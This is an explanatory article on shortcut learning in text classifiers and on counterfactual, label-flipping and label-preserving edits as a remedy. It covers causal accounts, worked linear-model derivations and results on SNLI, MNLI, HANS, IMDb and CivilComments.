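# Counterfactual synthetic training data against shortcut learning in text classifiers, and its effect on in-distribution accuracy

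## Shortcuts, counterfactual examples and how both are tested

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers usually start with a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text (studies in this area often use BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA). They then adjust its parameters so that its predictions match the labels of thousands of examples as closely as possible.

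For $n$ training texts $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, standard training looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$L(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as $f$ gives the correct label less probability. The formula does not depend on *why* a word goes with a label. If most training reviews that name a certain actor are positive, then putting weight on the name lowers the average loss, just as putting weight on "superb" does. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by inserting Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones, then training a classifier in the standard way. It labelled 75.9% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.0% when the inserted name matched the review's label and fell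 to 57.4% when the name suggested the wrong label.

The actor's name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It is part of the review's context, along with topic, genre, style and the author's identity. The reviewer's verdict is the label-relevant content, the part of the text that makes its label correct. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for a shortcut to arise. Some factor must affect the text, and that factor must be correlated with the label in the training data for reasons that need not hold in general. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. One hospital sees more cases of the disease and also opens its notes with a standard paragraph, so the paragraph predicts the disease in the training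 data but not in notes from a hospital outside it.

How hard a well-fitted classifier leans on a shortcut follows from simple arithmetic. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that the label $Y$ (0 or 1) influences the text only through the label-relevant content, and that this content and the shortcut $S$ are independent once the label is known. The log-odds that best fit the training data are then a sum:

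$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \text{log-odds}^{*}(x) + \log\frac{P(S=s\mid Y=1)}{P(S=s\mid Y=0)}$$

The starred term is what the label-relevant content alone justifies. The other term depends only on the shortcut, and it vanishes only if the shortcut value is equally common under both labels. In one of their experiments, the texts are short biographies labelled "attorney" or "paralegal", and 95% of the training biographies under each label have the gender paired with that label. The second term then multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the label paired with the subject's gender. If the job description favours attorney by 4 to 1 but the subject has the "paralegal" gender, the odds become 4 to 19, and the probability of attorney drops from 80% to about 17%. That probability is correct on the training distribution, which is why the classifier learns to use gender.

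### The hypothesis-only test

Natural language inference (NLI) offers a very direct way to catch a shortcut. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which was built by showing photo captions to about 2,500 crowd workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the example captions in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

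In natural language inference (NLI), the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore score close to 33.3%, the accuracy of guessing among three equally common labels. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, tested this with ELECTRA-Small, a small pre-trained network. It reached 89.4% when trained on full pairs and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone.

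The exact figure depends on the set-up. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports 69.4% without the premise and 88.3% with it for the same architecture. The effect does not require a modern network. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues scored well above the guessing rate with a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs.

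Crowd workers' writing habits can make the label predictable from the hypothesis alone. The quickest way to write a false caption is to negate the true one, and Román Jaimes found "nobody is" 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always under contradiction. A safe way to write a true caption is to be vague, so 93% of the hypotheses with "a human" are entailments. For a caption that might be true, workers added a detail that the photo neither confirmed nor ruled out: all 587 hypotheses with "tall human" are neutral. The strength of these clues varies by label. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 on its typical contradiction words, compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

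A score of 61.6% shows that shortcuts are available, but it takes other tests to show whether a classifier with access to both sentences relies on them. A score at chance level would not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a deliberately absurd version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the label's name replaces the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than guess on this dataset, while a classifier with both inputs can solve it without any inference.

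### Two ways to edit a text

A counterfactual example is an edited text that shows what the original would have been with one factor changed and the rest kept. Which factor the editor changes makes all the difference. Suppose that in some training set most reviews of horror films are negative and most reviews of romantic comedies are positive, and take this invented review:

| Version | Text | Label |
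|---|---|---|
| Original | A low-budget horror film, and a dull one: I checked my watch twice before the first murder. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | A low-budget horror film, and a gripping one: I forgot my watch until the last murder. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | A low-budget romantic comedy, and a dull one: I checked my watch twice before the first kiss. | Negative |

The label-flipping edit changes the label-relevant content and leaves the context alone. When the training set contains both the original and this edit, "horror" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label within the pair. Only the words that the editor changed distinguish the two texts, so training has to put weight on them. The editor doesn't need to know that genre is the shortcut, because everything the edit leaves unchanged appears under both labels. However, the classifier learns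 nothing from the pair about label-relevant words that the edit does not vary, such as "tedious" or "badly acted". The coverage of the edits is how many of the relevant features they vary.

A label-preserving edit changes the shortcut feature but keeps the label. For example, it can change the film in a negative review to a romantic comedy and keep the verdict word for word, in a dataset where reviews of romantic comedies tend to be positive. A classifier that changes its prediction between the two texts must be wrong on one of them, so training reduces the weight on genre. Someone has to identify the shortcut before making this kind of edit. The pair also doesn't show which features determine the label, since a classifier that predicted "negative" for every text would get both right.

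Feder and colleagues write the two edits as $X(Y=\tilde y)$, the text under another label, and $X(Z=\tilde z)$, the text under another value of the context factor $Z$. In practice, an editor has to decide how much of the text to change. Turning horror into romance, for example, also turned a murder into a kiss. Feder and colleagues raise the same question about changing a text from American to British English, where "colors" should clearly become "colours" but it is much less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". Editors can make the changes by hand (as they did for the first training set of label-flipping edits), swap keywords from a list, or have a language model rewrite the text.

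### The datasets

Five datasets come up again and again:

- IMDb is a collection of film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.
- SNLI has 570,152 premise–hypothesis pairs, all based on photo captions.
- MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected in much the same way, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing, among them fiction, telephone calls and travel guides.
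- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, is an NLI test set of 30,000 template sentences that target shortcuts based on word overlap.
- CivilComments consists of comments on online articles, with a toxicity label and a record of the identity groups each comment mentions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, published the data, and most later work uses the version in *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for changes between training and test data.

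### Five kinds of test

The ordinary test measures in-distribution accuracy on held-out texts from the same source as the training data. It rarely reveals shortcuts, because the same shortcuts work on the test texts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test set. A classifier that has learned this pattern can therefore use it to score higher on the test. The other four tests are meant to measure out-of-distribution accuracy in some sense.

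One test moves the classifier to a new domain. Williams and colleagues kept five of MNLI's ten genres out of the training set, and their strongest network scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. These similar scores do not rule out shortcuts, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under similar instructions, and their habits could easily have carried over. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is true of word overlap, attributing the scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI to crowdsourcing rather than to any one genre. The same network did much worse when moved to another dataset, scoring 60.7% on SNLI after training on MNLI, compared with 86.7% after training on SNLI. Part of that gap may simply reflect unfamiliar material, so a low score in a new domain does not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut.

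A contrast set pairs original test texts with small edits that change the correct label. Its main measure is consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly. Gardner and colleagues had experts write such edits for ten datasets. In one IMDb review, "copious" gags became "hilarious", and a film that failed to connect with its audience now did so. Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. Román Jaimes made a version of SNLI in which a language model edits the premise and the hypothesis stays fixed. A hypothesis-only classifier must score 0% consistency on it, since its answer cannot change when the label does. The ordinary classifier had 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency, so it got exactly one text right in about 36% of the pairs and both wrong in well under 1%. A classifier that gives both texts the same answer because they share a hypothesis would be expected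 to get one right and one wrong, whereas a generally weak classifier would get both wrong fairly often. Gardner and colleagues stress that passing a contrast set is much weaker evidence than failing one, because the edits sample only a few of the possible small changes to each text.

Reversed-shortcut tests make the shortcut point to the wrong label. Grunenwald and colleagues added an artificial cue word to film plots labelled thriller or romance. The cue matched the label in 70% of plots in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They also corrupted a fifth of the labels so that the plot itself did not perfectly predict the label. Accuracy was 81.2% in distribution but fell to 14.7%, far below the 50% expected by chance, when the cue always pointed to the wrong genre. Matton and colleagues found that large language models also relied on a shortcut. They fine-tuned six models,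 with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on the attorney and paralegal biographies, then tested them with the link between occupation and gender reversed. They measured how often a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where chance is 0.5. The average was 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the training objective, compared with about 0.94 for models trained on balanced data.

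HANS is a similar test for a shortcut that occurs naturally in the training data. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Half of the examples in HANS follow the rule or a narrower variant of it, and the other half break it. The four networks they tested in 2019, including BERT, scored well on MNLI and almost perfectly on the half that follows the rule, but mostly below 10% on the other half, where chance is 50%.

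The last kind of test, worst-group accuracy, uses an existing test set. It divides the texts into groups by label and context and measures accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. CivilComments has sixteen groups: toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. For MNLI, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses six groups, the three labels with and without a negation word such as "never". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments in the standard way and measured 92.6% average accuracy and 59.0% worst-group accuracy. Among the methods that *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compares on this dataset, standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

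### Why a gain on one test need not appear on another

Each of these tests varies only certain features, so it shows an improvement only if the remedy has dealt with one of them. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI together with a second model that had access only to known shortcuts, which was meant to make BERT less likely to learn those shortcuts. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. Accuracy on SNLI, a new domain for this classifier, was 80.0%, against 80.1% with standard training, so testing only on SNLI would have missed the improvement.

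Rankings can even reverse between benchmarks. The same method came first on HANS but reached only 64.7% in the worst group of CivilComments, where retraining just the classifier's last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%. Under standard training, RoBERTa beats BERT by about 22 points on HANS but trails it by 3 in the worst CivilComments group. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that stronger pre-training helps against word overlap but does not separate mentions of identity from toxicity. That seems plausible, since general text contains many examples where word order matters but nothing in particular that teaches a model to treat identity mentions and toxicity as unrelated.

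A gain on one test can also come with a loss on another. Grunenwald and colleagues retrained their film-review classifier with a strong penalty on features whose link to the label varied between two parts of the training data. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with misleading actor names inserted, but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews with no inserted name.

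## Why decoupling context from labels changes what a classifier learns

Adding edited reviews can remove the correlation between genre and label. The remaining features should then work better on other data if the link between genre and verdict is an accident of how the data arose, while the link between "dull" and a negative verdict is not. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) tries to make this argument precise with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B.

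### Which comes first, the text or the label?

The causal relationship between a text and its label can run in either direction. In the causal interpretation, the text influences the label. An annotator reads a finished comment and decides whether it is toxic, so different words could have led to a different label. In the anti-causal interpretation, a label such as a reviewer's existing dislike of a film shapes the text of the review. This is called anti-causal because the classifier has to infer a cause (the label) from its effect (the text).

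SNLI and MNLI fit the anti-causal reading because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to match a given label. Feder and colleagues classify content moderation as causal, which would cover CivilComments. Film reviews can be either, depending on whether the label is the reviewer's own opinion or a later reader's judgement of the text.

Kaushik and colleagues drew a diagram for each reading:

| Reading | Diagram |
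|---|---|
| Causal | $x_2 \leftarrow z \rightarrow x_1 \rightarrow y$ |
| Anti-causal | $x_2 \leftarrow q \leftarrow z \rightarrow y \rightarrow x_1$ |

Here $y$ is the label, $x_1$ the label-relevant content, $x_2$ the shortcut and $z$ a hidden common cause. In the horror example, $z$ could be the studio's budget, if studios with small budgets make more horror films and also more dull ones. The anti-causal diagram has one more hidden variable, $q$, which could be the film's genre. Genre leads to genre words in the review, just as the opinion $y$ leads to words of praise or complaint. Neither diagram has an arrow between the shortcut and the label, so the two are correlated only because $z$ affects both.

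That correlation alone doesn't force a classifier to use the shortcut. Take the causal diagram, let every arrow have strength 1, give every variable its own random noise with variance 1, and predict $y$ by least squares (the weighted sum of features with the smallest average squared error). The label-relevant content gets weight 1 and the shortcut gets 0, because genre adds nothing once the classifier has the words that decided the label. The shortcut comes in when the classifier sees $x_1$ only through measurement noise. If that noise has variance $v$, the formulas of Kaushik and colleagues give

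$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3+2v}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v}{3+2v}$$

With $v = 1$, the weights on the label-relevant content and the shortcut are 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. As the noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text, learned from limited data, has an effect similar to that of measurement noise, although the text itself is not a noisy measurement. They argue this by analogy and don't derive it.

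In the anti-causal diagram, a reviewer's words are imperfect evidence of the opinion behind them, so genre helps a little even when the classifier reads every word perfectly. With the same unit strengths and variances, least squares assigns a coefficient of 0.625 to the label-relevant content and 0.125 to the shortcut.

Label-flipping edits are interventions on these diagrams. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, which removes every arrow into it. In the causal reading, the editor sets $x_1$ by rewriting the verdict, so the studio's budget no longer influences it. In the anti-causal reading, the experimenter sets the label $y$, and the editor simulates the review that the same person would have written about the same film with the opposite opinion. Both interventions cut the only path between the shortcut and the label, so a classifier trained on the resulting data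 gives the shortcut no weight, even if $x_1$ is measured with noise.

An experimenter running a textbook intervention would normally set the variable at random. Editing differs only in that each text appears twice, once with its original label and once rewritten to have the opposite one.

### Ideal edits in a linear model

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used an anti-causal model that is simple enough to solve by hand. Their version allows any number of features, but one of each kind is enough to see the mechanism. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label-relevant feature $x_r$ and the shortcut $x_s$ both follow it:

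$$x_r = y + \varepsilon_r, \qquad x_s = y + \varepsilon_s$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so each feature has mean $y$ given the label $y$. The two features are indistinguishable in the original training data, so no amount of it can reveal that the relation between $x_s$ and $y$ may change in other data.

Least squares picks the weights $w_r$ and $w_s$ that minimise the average of $(y - w_r x_r - w_s x_s)^2$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations, where $E$ stands for the average over the training data:

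$$E[x_r^2]\,w_r + E[x_r x_s]\,w_s = E[x_r y]$$

$$E[x_r x_s]\,w_r + E[x_s^2]\,w_s = E[x_s y]$$

On the original data, $E[x_r^2]$ and $E[x_s^2]$ each equal 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), and the other three averages are 1. The equations become $2w_r + w_s = 1$ and $w_r + 2w_s = 1$, so both weights are 1/3.

Now add an ideal edit of every example. The edit flips the label to $y' = -y$, shifts the label-relevant feature by $-2y$ and leaves the shortcut alone:

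$$x_r' = x_r - 2y = y' + \varepsilon_r, \qquad x_s' = x_s = -y' + \varepsilon_s$$

The label-relevant feature now looks exactly as it would in a natural example with the new label, while the shortcut points the wrong way. The averages change as follows (for the edits, $y$ means the new label):

| Average of | Originals | Edits | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_r^2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_s^2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
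| $x_r x_s$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_r y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_s y$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With both halves in the training set, the equations reduce to $2w_r = 1$ and $2w_s = 0$, so $w_r = 1/2$ and $w_s = 0$. The edits reverse the shortcut's correlation with the label, so the correlation cancels across the two halves, and the label-relevant feature gains some of the weight the shortcut had.

No classifier, whether or not it is fitted by least squares, could use the shortcut to predict better, because in the combined data the shortcut has the same distribution under both labels and is independent of $x_r$ given the label. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) describe the same goal in terms of information. They say the edited dataset should keep high mutual information between the target signal and the label while reducing the mutual information between spurious signals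 and the label.

Joshi and He derive the shift of $-2y$ as the edit that makes the flipped label most likely. Read literally, their formula maximises the probability of the new label given the text, and that probability keeps rising as the edit gets larger. The shift is $-2y$ if one instead maximises the probability of the text given the new label, so that the edit produces a typical example of the other class. This is also a more sensible target for an editor, who only has to turn a dull film into a gripping one.

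The derivation also assumes that the edits change every label-relevant feature, since one that they leave unchanged looks just like a shortcut. And it assumes that the edits don't change the shortcut, which is hard to guarantee. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) raises this problem for models that score chatbot answers, where an edit meant to change one quality of an answer can inadvertently change spurious ones too. If the edit in the model above also shifts the shortcut halfway, to an average of 0, the same calculation gives weights of about 0.45 and 0.18. If it shifts the shortcut all the way, the edited examples are indistinguishable from new originals, and both weights return to 1/3.

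Label-preserving edits can reach the same solution. If the edit shifts $x_s$ by $-2y$ and keeps both $x_r$ and the label, the averages and weights for the combined data are the same as those in the table.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, give a more general guarantee for label-preserving edits. They consider all distributions that differ only in how common each context value is under each label, and assume that all the label-relevant information can be recovered from the text. The best classifier when context and label are independent then has the same accuracy on all of these distributions, and no other classifier has higher worst-case accuracy.

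Ideal counterfactual edits train a classifier for the case where context and label are independent. For example, if the context is the writing style of the caregiver who wrote a clinical note, the ideal training set contains each patient's note as every caregiver would have written it. With unlimited data, the average loss on this set equals the loss under independence. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so accuracy can still fall in-distribution, where the shortcut was helping.

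### Counterfactual invariance

The property that label-preserving edits aim for has a formal definition. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier $f$ counterfactually invariant to a context factor $Z$ if changing that factor never changes the prediction:

$$f(X(Z=z)) = f(X(Z=z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Changing a detail unrelated to sentiment, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in "tasty Mexican food", should not change the predicted sentiment. This requirement applies to each text separately, so a classifier that makes equally many mistakes in both directions still fails it.

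Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so researchers cannot check the condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what it implies for observable data. These implications depend on the causal direction, and on whether context and label are linked through a common cause or through selection (when both affect which texts get into the dataset).

| How the data arose | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
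|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Among texts with the same label, predictions are independent of context |
| The text causes the label, and a common cause links label and context | Predictions are independent of context overall |
| The text causes the label, selection links label and context, and the association is purely spurious | Among texts with the same label, predictions are independent of context |

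An invented example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that 80% of romance reviews and 30% of horror reviews are positive, and that a classifier ignores genre and correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews. It will call 74% of the romance reviews positive and 34% of the horror reviews. This gap is appropriate because romance reviews really are positive more often. A training penalty that pushed the two rates together would make the classifier worse, while a penalty that compares romance and horror only within each label would not change it.

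In a causal example from Veitch and colleagues, the label is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review, and the context is the review's sentiment. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Here, comparisons within each label are misleading. A negative review probably comes from a product category where people vote less generously, so if it still earned a "helpful" label, it was probably better written than a positive review with the same label. A classifier that judges only writing quality will therefore score negative reviews higher within that label, even though it ignores sentiment.

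Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. In one test, on anti-causal data, they planted an artificial shortcut by altering common words such as "the", then switched it in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The matching penalty, which compares predictions within each label, reduced the rate to 1.4% with little effect on in-distribution accuracy. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and in-distribution accuracy was very low when sensitivity was low. On another anti-causal task, with sentiment as a natural shortcut, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. On MNLI, only the matching penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

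Even the right penalty enforces only a consequence of invariance, not invariance itself. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give the example of a variable that copies the context when a hidden coin lands one way and reverses it when the coin lands the other way. The variable is statistically independent of the context, yet changing the context would always change the variable. They prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often such changes occur. Veitch and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, though in their experiments the matching penalty did reduce sensitivity to the context.

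Edited pairs of texts that differ only in context directly test whether a classifier is invariant to context, and using them doesn't require working out the causal direction to choose a penalty. But they depend on accurate edits. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) analyses editors, human or machine, that guess a text's most likely context and then edit as if the guess were right. For example, a positive tone most likely comes from a straightforward reviewer who likes the product, but not always. Training on such edits may not produce an invariant classifier.

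Invariance can also be the wrong goal. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, but an invariant classifier has to ignore that detail because enthusiasm influenced it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier therefore doesn't always have the best worst-case performance. It does if every context value occurs with more than one label and the association is purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text influenced by the context add nothing to the prediction once the context is accounted for.

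*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely spurious features are less common in language tasks than those that also affect the correct label. For example, negation is a shortcut for contradiction in SNLI and MNLI, but deleting "not" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label. Keeping the old label after such an edit would usually add a wrongly labelled example.

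*Competency Problems* (2021) takes a stricter view that does not depend on causes. In tasks that require language understanding, it treats every simple correlation between a single feature and the label as an artifact. "Superb" is then as suspect as "horror", because a competent reader would never decide the label from one word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares this statistical definition with the causal one and objects that the statistical one treats all such correlations alike. The difference matters for label-flipping edits, which break the link between "horror" and the label but leave "superb" mostly in positive reviews, as they should on the causal account.

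### Replacing words with noise

One can test the causal account without training on any edited texts. If the words that editors change correspond to $x_1$ in the diagrams, scrambling those words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on the shortcut and reduce its accuracy most out of distribution. Scrambling all the other words should make it rely less on the shortcut.

Kaushik and colleagues ran this test on 1,700 original IMDb reviews, each paired with a human edit that flipped its label. They replaced a growing share of either the edited or the unedited words with random vocabulary words, trained several classifiers on the altered reviews and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no replacement to full replacement. IMDb is the in-distribution test, and Yelp is one of the out-of-distribution tests.

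| Classifier | Noise on | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | Edited words | −11.1 | −28.4 |
| Linear (support vector machine) | Other words | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| Recurrent network | Edited words | −17.7 | −24.8 |
| Recurrent network | Other words | −9.8 | +4.2 |
| BERT | Edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

For the linear classifier, the two kinds of noise lower in-distribution accuracy by about the same amount but have opposite effects on accuracy on Yelp. On the edited versions of the IMDb reviews, its accuracy is 51.8% without noise, 17.1% with noise on the edited words and 74.3% with noise on the other words. Since 17.1% is far below chance, the classifier trained with noise on the edited words was mostly predicting the label from the context, which the editors had left unchanged.

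BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words with random ones raised its Yelp accuracy slightly, from 83.7% to 85.4%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 70.1%. A plausible reason is that BERT relies on grammatical context to interpret the remaining words, and a review made up largely of random words has none. The relative pattern still holds, since noise on the edited words lowered BERT's Yelp accuracy much more.

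Which words receive the noise seems to matter, not just how much noise is added. When Kaushik and colleagues used a neural network's attention weights instead of human editors to pick the "important" words, the contrast disappeared. The linear classifier lost 4.0 points on Yelp with noise on the chosen words and 5.5 with noise on the rest.

The results for NLI are harder to interpret. With noise on the words that people had marked as relevant, BERT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on SNLI and by 22 to 25 on MNLI. Noise on the other words lowered it by about 6 points on SNLI and 5 on MNLI, so there was no out-of-distribution gain. But this experiment used only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of them had far more marked than unmarked words. Noise on the marked words therefore destroyed more of the text, which could explain much of the difference. The film reviews have more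 unmarked than marked words, which makes the Yelp result more convincing.

Together, these experiments are decent evidence that human editors change words whose link to the label carries over to new data, and that much of the text they leave unchanged is useful mainly in distribution. They are only indirect evidence that training on the edits helps, because every classifier in the table was trained on original reviews with noise added.

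Kaushik and colleagues "freely acknowledge the speculative nature" of their analysis and concede that real text differs from a linear model with neatly separated variables. They also point out that a shortcut can still work on new data. A link between genre and sentiment in book reviews is unlikely to help with reviews of kitchen appliances, but it may well hold for audiobooks, where a classifier that had stopped using genre could do worse.

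## Finding the context that a classifier exploits

Label-preserving edits require someone to identify the shortcut first, and the search usually starts with word counts.

### Word statistics

A simple score for a word or phrase $w$ and a label $l$ is $\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$, which compares how common the label is among uses of $w$ with how common it is overall. Its weakness is that a phrase used once gets the same top score as a phrase used a thousand times, always under one label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, therefore used local mutual information, which also takes frequency into account:

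$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = P(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

Here $P(w,l)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs under label $l$, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases. In FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, the top two-word phrase for refuted claims was "did not", with 83% of its uses under that label. The phrase "to be" was also in the top ten, though only 50% of its uses were under that label.

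Very common phrases cause more trouble in SNLI. Román Jaimes found that "in the" came first for contradiction, with 33,127 uses, although only 42% of them were contradictions. "Nobody is", which always marks contradiction, came sixth. His log-frequency version replaces the frequency with its logarithm:

$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l) = \log\text{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

With three equally common labels, "nobody is" now scores about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2, and "in the" about 9.5 × 0.23 = 2.2. Every phrase in the new top fifteen occurs in contradictions at least 83% of the time. Román Jaimes used such lists to choose which training pairs a language model should edit.

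It isn't obvious that "in the" is just noise, though. *Competency Problems* uses a significance test instead, where $\hat p$ is the share of a word's $n$ uses that have the label and $p_0$ is the share expected by chance (1/3 in SNLI):

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

By this formula, "nobody is" scores about 60 and "in the" about 33, while the paper's strict threshold for single words is roughly 5. The highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to". When the researchers gave a trained SNLI classifier single words, each paired with an empty sentence, high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 points more than low-scoring words did. So common words may well influence predictions, although these inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

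Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance in a large dataset. Suppose that, in a two-label task, annotators discard 10% of the examples in which a word goes with the "wrong" label. Under the model in *Competency Problems*, the word then appears with its favoured label 1/(2 − 0.1) = 52.6% of the time. Collecting more data the same way leaves this small deviation from 50% in place and makes it easier to detect.

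### Concepts that no single word carries

*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcuts that word lists miss. In its example, most of the training reviews that mention food, such as burgers and salsa, are positive. The classifier then labels a complaint about an "overdressed and underwhelming" Thai steak as positive, although "Thai steak" never occurred in training. A likely reason is that pre-trained networks represent related words by similar vectors, so what the classifier learns about burgers carries over to steak.

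To measure this, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark which reviews mention a given concept. On "service", it agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time. For a concept $C$ and two labels, their measure is

$$\text{Bias@C} = (A^{+}_{C} - A^{-}_{C}) - (A^{+}_{\text{no }C} - A^{-}_{\text{no }C})$$

where $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ are the accuracies on positive and negative reviews. The second bracket corrects for any general lean towards one label. A positive result means that the classifier leans more towards "positive" when the concept is present.

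When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on IMDb, the bias was 12.1 points for music and 2.5 for comedy. These numbers compare different reviews, so they can also reflect how hard the reviews are to classify. For example, Yelp reviews that mention service are mostly negative, so a shortcut would make the bias for service negative, but it was +2.4.

Retraining gives better evidence, because the test reviews stay the same. When Zhou and colleagues removed all positive service reviews from the Yelp training data, the bias changed from +2.4 to −3.9. In another set of restaurant reviews, keeping only the positive reviews that mention food changed the bias from −0.7 to +14.9. Music was an exception, because its bias fell from 12.1 to 8.3 after the researchers made the training data more one-sided.

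Masking the ten words most strongly associated with each concept reduced the average size of the bias only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.4 points over eight concepts. Ten words are a small part of the vocabulary of food or music, so a longer list might have worked better, but it would also have removed more of each review.

### A correlation in the data is not proof of use

Word statistics and the hypothesis-only test describe a dataset, and a classifier trained on that dataset may or may not use the correlations in it.

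In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested RoBERTa with both the premise and the hypothesis as input. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, usually with no access to the premise, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A classifier that relied on the hypothesis alone would fail on most of these. RoBERTa got about 73% right on average, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Accuracy ranged from 90% for contradictions turned into entailments to 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the 42% suggests that clues in the hypothesis sometimes outweighed it, so the title is too strong.

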